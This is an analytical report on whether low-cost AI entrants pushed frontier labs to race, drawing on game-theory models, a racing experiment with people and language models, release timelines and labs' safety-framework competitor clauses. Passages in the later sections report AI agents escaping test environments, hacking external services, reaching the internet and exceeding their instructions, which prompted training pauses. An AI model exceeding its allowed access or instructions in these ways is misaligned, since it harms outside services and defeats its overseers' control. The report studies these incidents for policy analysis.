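That assumes each firm knows the other is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the chance that a rival would never stop, whatever happened. If firms think a rational rival is too unlikely, every equilibrium ends in disaster. Better monitoring helps only up to a point. In the same example, if a firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 5%, even instant news wouldn't make it worth stopping first.

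Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can also make things worse before it makes them better. Suppose two firms could stop together on a known date. If news is slow, waiting to confirm that the other has stopped is risky, so both may stop as planned. If news is faster, each is tempted to keep going until it has confirmation. When the chance of a rational rival is 8%, stopping together breaks down once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only below about 0.6. Between those two delays, racing to disaster is the only outcome.

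A low-cost entrant could weaken trust simply by being unfamiliar. The leading American labs may have a fair idea of whether the others would stop, but much less idea of whether a young company in Beijing would. This concern is plausible, but neither paper provides evidence about what real companies believe.

### What if every lab published everything?

A lab can see a rival's progress without being able to use it. Gan, who calculated how hard competing labs would race (see above), also considered what would happen if every lab immediately published every discovery about AI capabilities.

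All labs would then work from one shared frontier, so each would have the same chance of winning the prize however hard it worked. Each lab's research would also move every other lab forward and add to the danger they all face. If one of N labs did a little more research, it would change the industry's total hazard and everyone's finishing date in the same proportion, 1/N. The lab would therefore weigh the whole hazard against the benefit of finishing sooner, exactly as the labs would if they set their speed together.

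With Gan's main inputs for three labs, full publication would therefore cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, the same reduction as under the common rule described earlier.

Gan gives three reasons why real open releases fall short of this:

- A lab that publishes after a delay has a head start in the meantime, so some of the contest returns.
- Labs keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
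- Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

Moonshot's delay of about twelve days in releasing weights is probably the least important of these. With Gan's value for the benefit of a head start, it would raise a lab's odds against a rival by only about 3%.

Private research matters much more. Even the notable open releases that Mozilla examined came without the full data recipe, and the leading American labs don't publish the weights of their best models. When only followers publish, they help one another catch up, but the leaders' discoveries stay private and the contest for first place continues. Gan's third reason also looks different to the American labs, for whom Moonshot is the foreign rival.

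The arrangement would also need to be enforced, because if every other lab published everything, a lab that secretly withheld one important discovery would be the only one with a head start. Gan's result is therefore good evidence about what rewards racing within the model, but gives little reason to expect the current mix of open and closed labs to slow down.

### How people played a simplified race

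These models assume that firms calculate their best choices correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested what people actually do by recruiting participants online and pairing them as rival technology companies. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's previous moves and positions.

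| Choice | Steps forward | Points if the rival chose Safe | Points if the rival chose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2 |

A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, for an expected length of nine. Whoever had taken the most steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But winners, and only winners, could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

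Even when the maximum risk of a setback was 90%, players had a strong temptation to choose Unsafe. In a nine-round race, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 points each. If one of them made a single Unsafe move, that player would win outright and face only a 10% chance of a setback, for an average of about 99 points. If both always chose Unsafe, they would average 6.8 points each.

Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, which were that people would play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people more willing to gamble would play Unsafe more often. The data supported neither. From the second round onwards, participants in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time, and their answers to an earlier gambling task were not significantly related to how they played.

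In the 10% group, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The difference from each of the other groups was barely statistically significant. However, the researchers added this group after seeing how the first two groups behaved. Also, 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The difference in Unsafe choices was no longer significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

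### Copying a rival and falling behind

After these predictions failed, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. They found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so, and reported that people took more risks when they were behind. The table gives coefficients from four regressions. A positive coefficient means Unsafe play was more likely, and p is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship.

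| Regression | Rival's last move was Unsafe | Each step ahead of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Each factor separately | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| With combinations of factors | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With combinations and the player's first move | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| Type of model registered in advance | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

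The response to a rival is the stronger finding. Its coefficient of 0.863 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 2.4, which would raise a 50% chance to 70%. But the coefficient is much smaller and narrowly misses significance at the 5% level in the preregistered type of model, which gives each pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play. Part of the apparent copying may therefore come from some pairs being riskier throughout.

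The evidence that falling behind causes risk-taking is weak, despite the paper's title. Only one of the four coefficients for position is significant at the 5% level, and only barely. In the first row, being ahead goes with slightly more Unsafe play. The negative coefficients below it, which link being ahead to less Unsafe play, apply when both players had just chosen Safe. After a player's own Unsafe move, being ahead goes with more risk instead. Position is also hard to separate from earlier choices, because players get ahead by playing Unsafe. Domingos and Han warn that none of these associations establishes a cause.

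The copying result could plausibly apply to companies, since a lab that sees a rival gain from a shortcut may feel pressure to take it too. But participants saw every Unsafe move immediately, while a lab usually can't tell how much testing a rival has skipped, so it may react to an early release without knowing whether the rival was careless or just efficient. Only a winner who had taken risks could suffer the setback, so nobody had to worry about a disaster caused by someone else. The participants were also individuals playing for a few pounds, without the boards, safety staff and regulators that influence a company. The experiment therefore gives little reason to assume that a lagging entrant will be less careful than a leader.

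### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, repeated the race with seven language models as the players. They first reanalysed the human data, and their results were within 0.002 of the original for all four coefficients they checked. This confirms the calculations but doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

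| Players | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73–83% |

Players with similar averages could behave very differently. The researchers measured how much each piece of information helped a statistical model predict a player's next choice. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people, but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, whose average was almost the same. Claude Sonnet 5 was closest to people on this measure, at 51%, though it chose Unsafe much less often. Claude Opus 5 responded to risk far more strongly than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

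Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that players take more risks when they fall behind. But when the instructions described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 84% to 87% of the time in every position.

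Adding players had no consistent effect. GPT-5-nano's rate was 16% with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. The payoffs and instruction length also changed, so these differences can't isolate the effect of adding a competitor.

The models also may not have understood the game. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions that required it to update the state of the race after a move. The check didn't cover any of the seven models in the main comparison.

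These results are weak evidence about companies, but they could matter if a lab let AI agents decide how much testing to do. Across the models tested this way, changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. When the instructions contained no such description, being last instead of leading raised GPT-5-nano's rate by 13 points.

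## Whether labs released sooner and tested less

Low-cost entrants could shorten AI timelines in three ways. Labs might release finished models earlier than they had planned. The frontier might advance faster, so that a given capability first exists sooner. Or many more people might get a dangerous capability sooner, by downloading a model. These can happen separately. For example, a lab that launches a finished model in January instead of March gives customers access two months earlier, but the technology doesn't advance faster. Launch dates, safety reports and capability trends provide evidence about the first two.

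### OpenAI's releases after R1

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 by promising much better models and writing, "We will pull up some releases." He also said OpenAI was "mostly" excited to continue with its research roadmap, according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*. This is the most direct evidence that a low-cost entrant changed a leading lab's release dates, but Altman didn't say which releases he meant or how much earlier they would come out.

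R1 can have had little effect on when OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In December, Altman said that o3-mini would launch around the end of January, Quartz reported. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, he wrote that OpenAI had finalised the model and planned to ship it in about two weeks, according to Windows Central. OpenAI released it on 31 January, exactly two weeks later. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, nevertheless described the release in its newsletter as a response to R1.

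Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, is a better candidate for a release that OpenAI brought forward. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced it on 2 February, 13 days after R1. It ran on an early version of o3, the larger model in the same family as o3-mini. But Altman had also said in December that the full o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, so a product built on o3 was roughly on schedule in early February. OpenAI didn't release o3 itself until April, later than Altman's statement implied.

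OpenAI launched Deep Research to subscribers paying $200 a month without publishing a system card. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that this appeared to break OpenAI's promise to publish safety reports for all significant new models. OpenAI published the *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, 23 days after the launch. According to the card, OpenAI had completed its safety tests and internal reviews before the first customers got access, and it tested further before offering the product to a larger group. If so, OpenAI didn't skip the tests, but outsiders couldn't read the results until customers had been using the product for three weeks.

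The card may have been missing because OpenAI rushed the launch, or because it decided that a product for one group of subscribers didn't need one yet. OpenAI published cards on launch day for o3-mini and for GPT-4.5, which came out on 27 February, so it had not stopped publishing them after R1.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while some testers of newer models got less than a week. The Financial Times relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also described less thorough tests with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI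 cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

The accounts differ on whom OpenAI was racing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) cites competition from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's. City AM lists Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Both retell the same newspaper report, so TechBriefly's version is weak evidence that DeepSeek caused the cuts to testing.

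The timing also gives little support to the idea that DeepSeek caused the cut in testing. Testing shrank over a period that began with GPT-4's release in March 2023, and most of that period had passed before R1 existed. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week. R1 may have added to the pressure to shorten tests, but the practice began before it.

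A shorter final testing period doesn't always mean proportionately less testing. OpenAI says in the Deep Research system card that it ran evaluations throughout training, with a final sweep before launch. Labs can also speed up tests by automating them. But the model keeps changing during training, so a version that passes an early test may behave differently from the one customers receive. The Financial Times' sources also complained about thoroughness as well as time, and faster tools would not explain less thorough testing.

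### Late and missing safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most capable model yet, in late March 2025 without publishing a safety report. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, wrote that the omission appeared to break three public promises Google had made: at the White House in 2023, under a G7 code of conduct later that year, and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. A spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. Google did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had received the model.

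Google published its Gemini 2.5 safety report weeks after launching the model. Experts found the report too thin to assess the model's risks (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). Google published technical reports only once it considered a model past the experimental stage, even though people were already using it. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it made in Seoul (Nolan, 2025).

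When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report in April 2025, it gave a different reason, saying that the model was not a frontier model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, criticised companies for using technical definitions of "frontier" as an excuse not to publish.

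| Model | Launched | Safety report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Same day |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 23 days later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Same day |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | Late March 2025 | Weeks later |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None at launch |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Same day |

The labs clearly fell short of their promises in several cases that spring, but the explanations people gave at the time had little to do with DeepSeek. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure to be first and best had become more common. The reporters pointed to growing rivalry among big technology companies and to politics. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's executive order on AI, and Vice President JD Vance had argued in Paris for putting growth ahead of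 safety.

Google sped up its releases. In May, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), said in *Google I/O 2025* that the company was "shipping faster than ever". It had once saved its best models for its annual conference, but was now just as likely to release one at another time. Competition with OpenAI alone could explain this, although DeepSeek would have given Google another reason not to wait.

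### An extra release, with extra testing

Altman said that Chinese open models, including DeepSeek's and Moonshot's Kimi K2, influenced OpenAI's decision to publish the gpt-oss models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*. This is a clearer case of cause and effect than any of the releases in early 2025, because OpenAI's CEO named both the rivals and the product.

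OpenAI still took longer than planned to release its open-weight models. It had already postponed the launch by a month when Altman announced in July 2025 that he was delaying it again, with no new date, for more safety tests. "Once weights are out, they can't be pulled back," he wrote, in a post reproduced by Awesome Capital's *OpenAI CEO* (2025). The models came out in August. Competition from open-weight developers had led OpenAI to a type of release it could not reverse, and that irreversibility gave it a reason to test for longer.

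### Releases around Kimi K3

K3 made a second burst of early releases seem likely. The day after its launch, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) quoted the analyst Kim Isenberg, who expected K3 to trigger a "code red" at some companies. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, eight days after K3 (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5*, 2026).

Eight days is far too short to train a new model, and Axios had reported on 17 July that Anthropic was already building Opus 5. Anthropic could still have moved the launch by days or weeks. But new models were appearing so often that one was likely to come out soon after K3 by chance. *The April 2026 frontier-model wave* (alckasoc, 2026) counted eight flagship models from eight developers between 12 and 30 April, three months before K3.

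OpenAI's releases also did not obviously speed up in 2026. The release dates come from OpenAI's release notes, alckasoc, Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* (2026) and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

| Model | Released in 2026 | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July | 77 |
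| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |

K3 appeared a week after GPT-5.6. The next gap was 56 days, shorter than the previous one but longer than the one before that, and the average gap is 61 days. A lab that releases a major model every 61 days has about a 13% chance of releasing one in any given eight-day period. If three such labs act independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 34%. Opus 5's timing is therefore weak evidence of a reaction to K3.

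The American government also affected these dates. According to Fortune, it initially told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners, which probably lengthened the 77-day gap. Its export controls, imposed on 12 June, led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July. Both episodes happened before K3 came out and had nothing to do with it.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. A model at that level may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. When Astra launched, OpenAI offered it first to a limited set of organisations and kept its strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System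 Card* (2026) the same day. Constellation Research thought OpenAI's pace had by then fallen behind that of both its rivals and the open-weight developers (*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, 2026).

Unlike Altman after R1, no leading lab appears to have said publicly that K3 brought a release forward.

### Did the frontier itself move faster?

Frontier capabilities began improving faster, but too early for R1, released in January 2025, to be the cause.

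METR, the testing organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete about half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In March 2025, METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (about 3.3-fold a year), but about every four months in 2024 and early 2025 (about 8-fold a year). Nearly all the models behind the faster figure came out before R1 could have influenced their training.

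Epoch AI's capabilities index combines results from many tests into one score. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. It linked the change to reasoning models and to labs' greater use of reinforcement learning.

Neither trend rules out a smaller effect. A few labs produce all the frontier models, so each trend has few data points, and a modest effect from R1 could easily go undetected. Progress might also have slowed in 2025 without pressure from R1. K3 is too recent for its effect to show in a trend, since any model a leading lab planned in response might still be in training.

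Reasoning models were the main technical advance of this period, and the American labs were already working on them. OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, and announced o3 in December. The Center for AI Safety argued that DeepSeek could add reasoning to V3 relatively easily because OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the approach worked. On that account, OpenAI learned little about reasoning from R1.

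### Who took up DeepSeek's methods

DeepSeek could also have sped up progress at the frontier by giving the leading labs better techniques. Its influence is easy to see among developers that publish their methods. Moonshot based the design of Kimi K2 closely on DeepSeek-V3. Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of DeepSeek's method of scoring each attempt against others in the same group. But these developers, like DeepSeek, were behind the frontier, and the borrowed methods helped them catch up.

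OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose too little about their training for outsiders to tell what they borrowed from DeepSeek. They probably had more to gain from its savings in memory and communication between chips than from its work on reasoning. But if Amodei was right that V3's cost was roughly on trend, Anthropic had already found comparable savings. The frontier labs therefore probably gained less from DeepSeek's published work than other labs behind the frontier did.

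### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its most important training within weeks of K3's release, which is evidence that a close rival does not always make a lab hurry.

The first pause followed an accident in July. During an internal test, several OpenAI models broke out of a controlled environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites this incident and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities as the reasons for slowing down.

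Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then let each kind of work resume once it had checked the safeguards. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI didn't give exact dates for the halt, but *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) places it in July. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

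OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. It also said that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The second pause began after an agent got onto the live internet on 20 September, during a training run that should have given it only a stored copy of the web. OpenAI stopped that run and later extended the pause to all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI decided on the wider pause around 25 September and said it would resume training only when it was confident of additional safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause ended on 1 October, so the wider halt lasted about six days. Condon's report connected the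 pause with several incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had exceeded their instructions while searching American government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents only hours before it announced the pause, but in its own report it gave the internet breach as the reason.

Safety failures caused both pauses, and OpenAI's August announcement doesn't mention Moonshot or any other competitor. In the earlier, smaller pause, OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks before K3 could have had much influence. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published four days after K3's launch, reports that the model had failed in ways that earlier tests missed.

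The two-week halt in reinforcement learning equals about 15% of K3's 95-day lag behind the leaders. It is harder to judge how much of its lead OpenAI gave up, because its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer while smaller-scale training continued.

The pauses show that a serious accident can outweigh the pressure from a close follower. That pressure may still have mattered, since OpenAI might have stopped for longer if K3 had been further behind. OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stop. It and Anthropic were both preparing to go public at valuations around a trillion dollars, according to Fortune (2026), and another break-in could have frightened investors. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. He expected the length of such efforts to depend partly on market pressure and partly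 on how hard it is to check that a model behaves as intended.

Anthropic at first took the opposite position, saying in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed its safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that by 1 September the company had disclosed that it had paused some of its training environments and used the pauses to add real-time monitoring and strengthen the barriers around its models. Its models had also taken unauthorised actions during tests, which gave it reasons of its own to pause. But Fortune wrote that the two companies now appeared to be competing to look more attentive to safety. If so, the rivalry between the leading American labs, which had helped to shorten testing in 2025, was for a time also rewarding caution.

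## How labs' safety commitments depend on what rivals do

In its safety framework, OpenAI promises strong safeguards but may lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model without similar protection. Anthropic used to do the same. Since February 2026, it has promised a lower minimum and said it will do more if its rivals are careful or far behind. Under either approach, a low-cost entrant with weak safeguards could affect what a much richer lab has to do.

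### Anthropic's exception, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

The policy linked levels of dangerous capability to sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and measures against theft of the model's weights. If Anthropic couldn't put the right safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described this as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without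 adequate protection.

A footnote allowed exceptions. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a "clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely to follow soon, and AI could help prevent it. Version 2, from October 2024, set a much easier test. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's capability thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said it would then work hard to persuade the American government to regulate the risk.

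DeepSeek could have met the test in version 2 just by matching a dangerous capability without matching Anthropic's safeguards, though it would hardly have counted as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.

Version 2 was looser in other ways too. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the maximum time between full evaluations went from three months to six. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation attacks, reasoning that those models were not yet capable enough to be dangerous. It later accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling its models. Version 2 also stopped covering the risk of a model copying itself out of Anthropic's systems and dealt only with people stealing the weights, according to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique on the online forum LessWrong.

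### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It turned several earlier commitments into industry recommendations or dropped them.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards aren't ready | Pause development and release | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Anthropic's commitment | Industry recommendation |
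| Showing that it has made the risks of automated AI research acceptable | Anthropic's commitment | Industry recommendation |
| ASL-3 protections | Anthropic's commitment | Still Anthropic's commitment |
| Regular reports on overall risk | No commitment | Every three to six months |

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, said its biggest change was dropping the implied promise to pause. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he recalled that such policies were originally meant in part to make developers work urgently on safeguards. If a company had said that training a more capable model would be unsafe without a certain protection, it would have to hurry to build that protection.

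Anthropic's main justification is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise based on what it expected rivals to do.

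Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's policy used to start from strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if a competitor fell short. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker ones, which Anthropic will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic therefore no longer needs evidence of a careless rival to do less, and it has to do more only when there is evidence that no careless rival is close.

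### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careful or far behind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has included an appendix on competitors since version 3.0. The wording below comes from version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force in mid-November. Two of the appendix's three commitments concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the policy's threshold for automated AI research. A model can cross it when AI could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when automation has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress.

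| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay its own AI? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make such an argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
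| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Anthropic's promises to delay don't apply when a close competitor has poor or unknown safeguards. Suppose OpenAI and Google could both show that they had contained catastrophic risk, but Moonshot was about to build a highly capable model and could not show this. Anthropic would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that all its close competitors were safe, so its promises would not require it to delay. A single low-cost entrant could therefore release Anthropic from these promises without taking any of its customers.

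The appendix doesn't define "soon". Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best public closed models when Moonshot released its weights. A follower that close would release Anthropic from its promise to contain the risk while it leads if "soon" means within six months, but not if it means within one month. The 64-day gap measures performance on public tests, however, and an entrant short of chips could be much further behind in automating AI research, which takes a great deal of computing power.

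Uncertainty also makes delay less likely, because Anthropic needs "clear" or "strong" evidence about its competitors before either promise applies, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell. It can still choose to pause. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it could do so in any circumstances, and version 3.4 says it would strongly consider pausing to make its models safer. But neither statement commits the company to pausing, so outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

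Anthropic's policy recommends that developers across the industry protect their model weights against the strongest likely attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. A careless entrant that stays outside such a regime could therefore raise the level of security Anthropic recommends, while making Anthropic's promises to delay less likely to apply.

### The threshold Anthropic says it has met

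The appendix became a practical matter in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in an amended share prospectus filed on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold for automated AI research. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

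The two statements are compatible, but they leave the appendix's effect unclear. The appendix's promises apply once Anthropic has a highly capable model or "will imminently develop" one. The prospectus doesn't say which future models Anthropic has in mind or when it expects them, and Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. If it decides that such a model is imminent, it will have to judge how close its competitors are and how safe they are.

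On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's policy allows such a pause whatever its rivals are doing, but the pause was more cautious than the company's written promises clearly required.

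### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025, in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework. The framework has two main levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. If OpenAI reaches the High level, it must have adequate safeguards before release, and at the Critical level it needs them during development as well. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions:

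- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework adds that OpenAI will share information to support this.

These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's old one, which a rival could have triggered by being only "on track" to reach a threshold. Anthropic also did not promise to stay safer than that rival.

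But competitors can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the internal group that judges whether safeguards are sufficient routinely considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The four conditions don't apply to this judgement. If a rival has already released a model with a dangerous capability, the group could accept fewer safeguards without OpenAI announcing a change to its requirements.

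OpenAI does not appear to have used the clause, and outsiders would probably know if it had, because it must announce any adjustment. It also had little excuse to use the clause in the area of hacking, since Kimi K3 scored less than half as much as the top American models in UK and American tests of its hacking skills in July 2026.

In August 2026, OpenAI said the framework no longer suited the systems it was building and that it was rewriting it for that reason. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the rewrite to that breach and to the possibility that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level, as the existing framework defines it, and said the model needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written in April 2025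 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It is unclear whether the rewritten version will keep the competitor clause.

Other large labs have made their precautions depend on what rivals do. Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's framework from the same month reserved its strictest measures for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so a capability that a rival had already released might not have triggered them.

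### Would lowering safeguards do much harm?

The argument for a clause like OpenAI's is that safeguards achieve less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose 100 people a year would try to misuse a model, and its safeguards stop 95 of them. If a rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards, and 80 of those 100 people can use it instead, the first lab's safeguards prevent only 19 people from getting help, at the same cost as before. But if only 20 people can use the rival's model, the safeguards still stop 76.

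The argument therefore depends more on how easily people who want to do harm can use the alternative than on its test score. Even if most of them can use it, lowering the safeguards would help up to 19 more people, and OpenAI would have to decide whether that meaningfully increased the risk.

The same reasoning can mislead if every lab uses it. Each could argue that its own model adds little to the danger from other labs' models, and all could proceed while the total danger was high.

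OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far its standards can fall. If two labs both had this rule, neither could use the other's standards as a reason to go below them. But a third developer with lower standards could lead both to lower theirs. The limit is especially weak when the other developer's model is open-weight, because almost any safeguard is more protective than those of a model whose users can remove them all.

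If several labs took Anthropic's approach and promised to do more only once they had strong evidence that the others were doing more, they could all stay at their minimum indefinitely. This resembles the case in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* where racing and pacing are both equilibria. Anthropic's promise to contain the risk when it has a clear lead avoids this problem only if no competitor is close.

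### Honesty and trust

Williams and Freund describe three choices Anthropic had in early 2026. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which it believed would make it fall behind and lose influence. It could keep the promise but use the exception when necessary, which would give it a reason to play down the danger its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. Williams and Freund prefer the third choice because they think an honest account of a company's limits is better than a commitment it won't follow.

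They also report Anthropic's argument that the old policy discouraged candour. If Anthropic declared that a model had reached a higher threshold, it would have to introduce very expensive safeguards or stop work, so it had a reason not to declare it. In November Anthropic said it had met the automated research threshold, which is some evidence that the new policy makes such admissions easier, though the law on share prospectuses also gave the company a reason to be frank.

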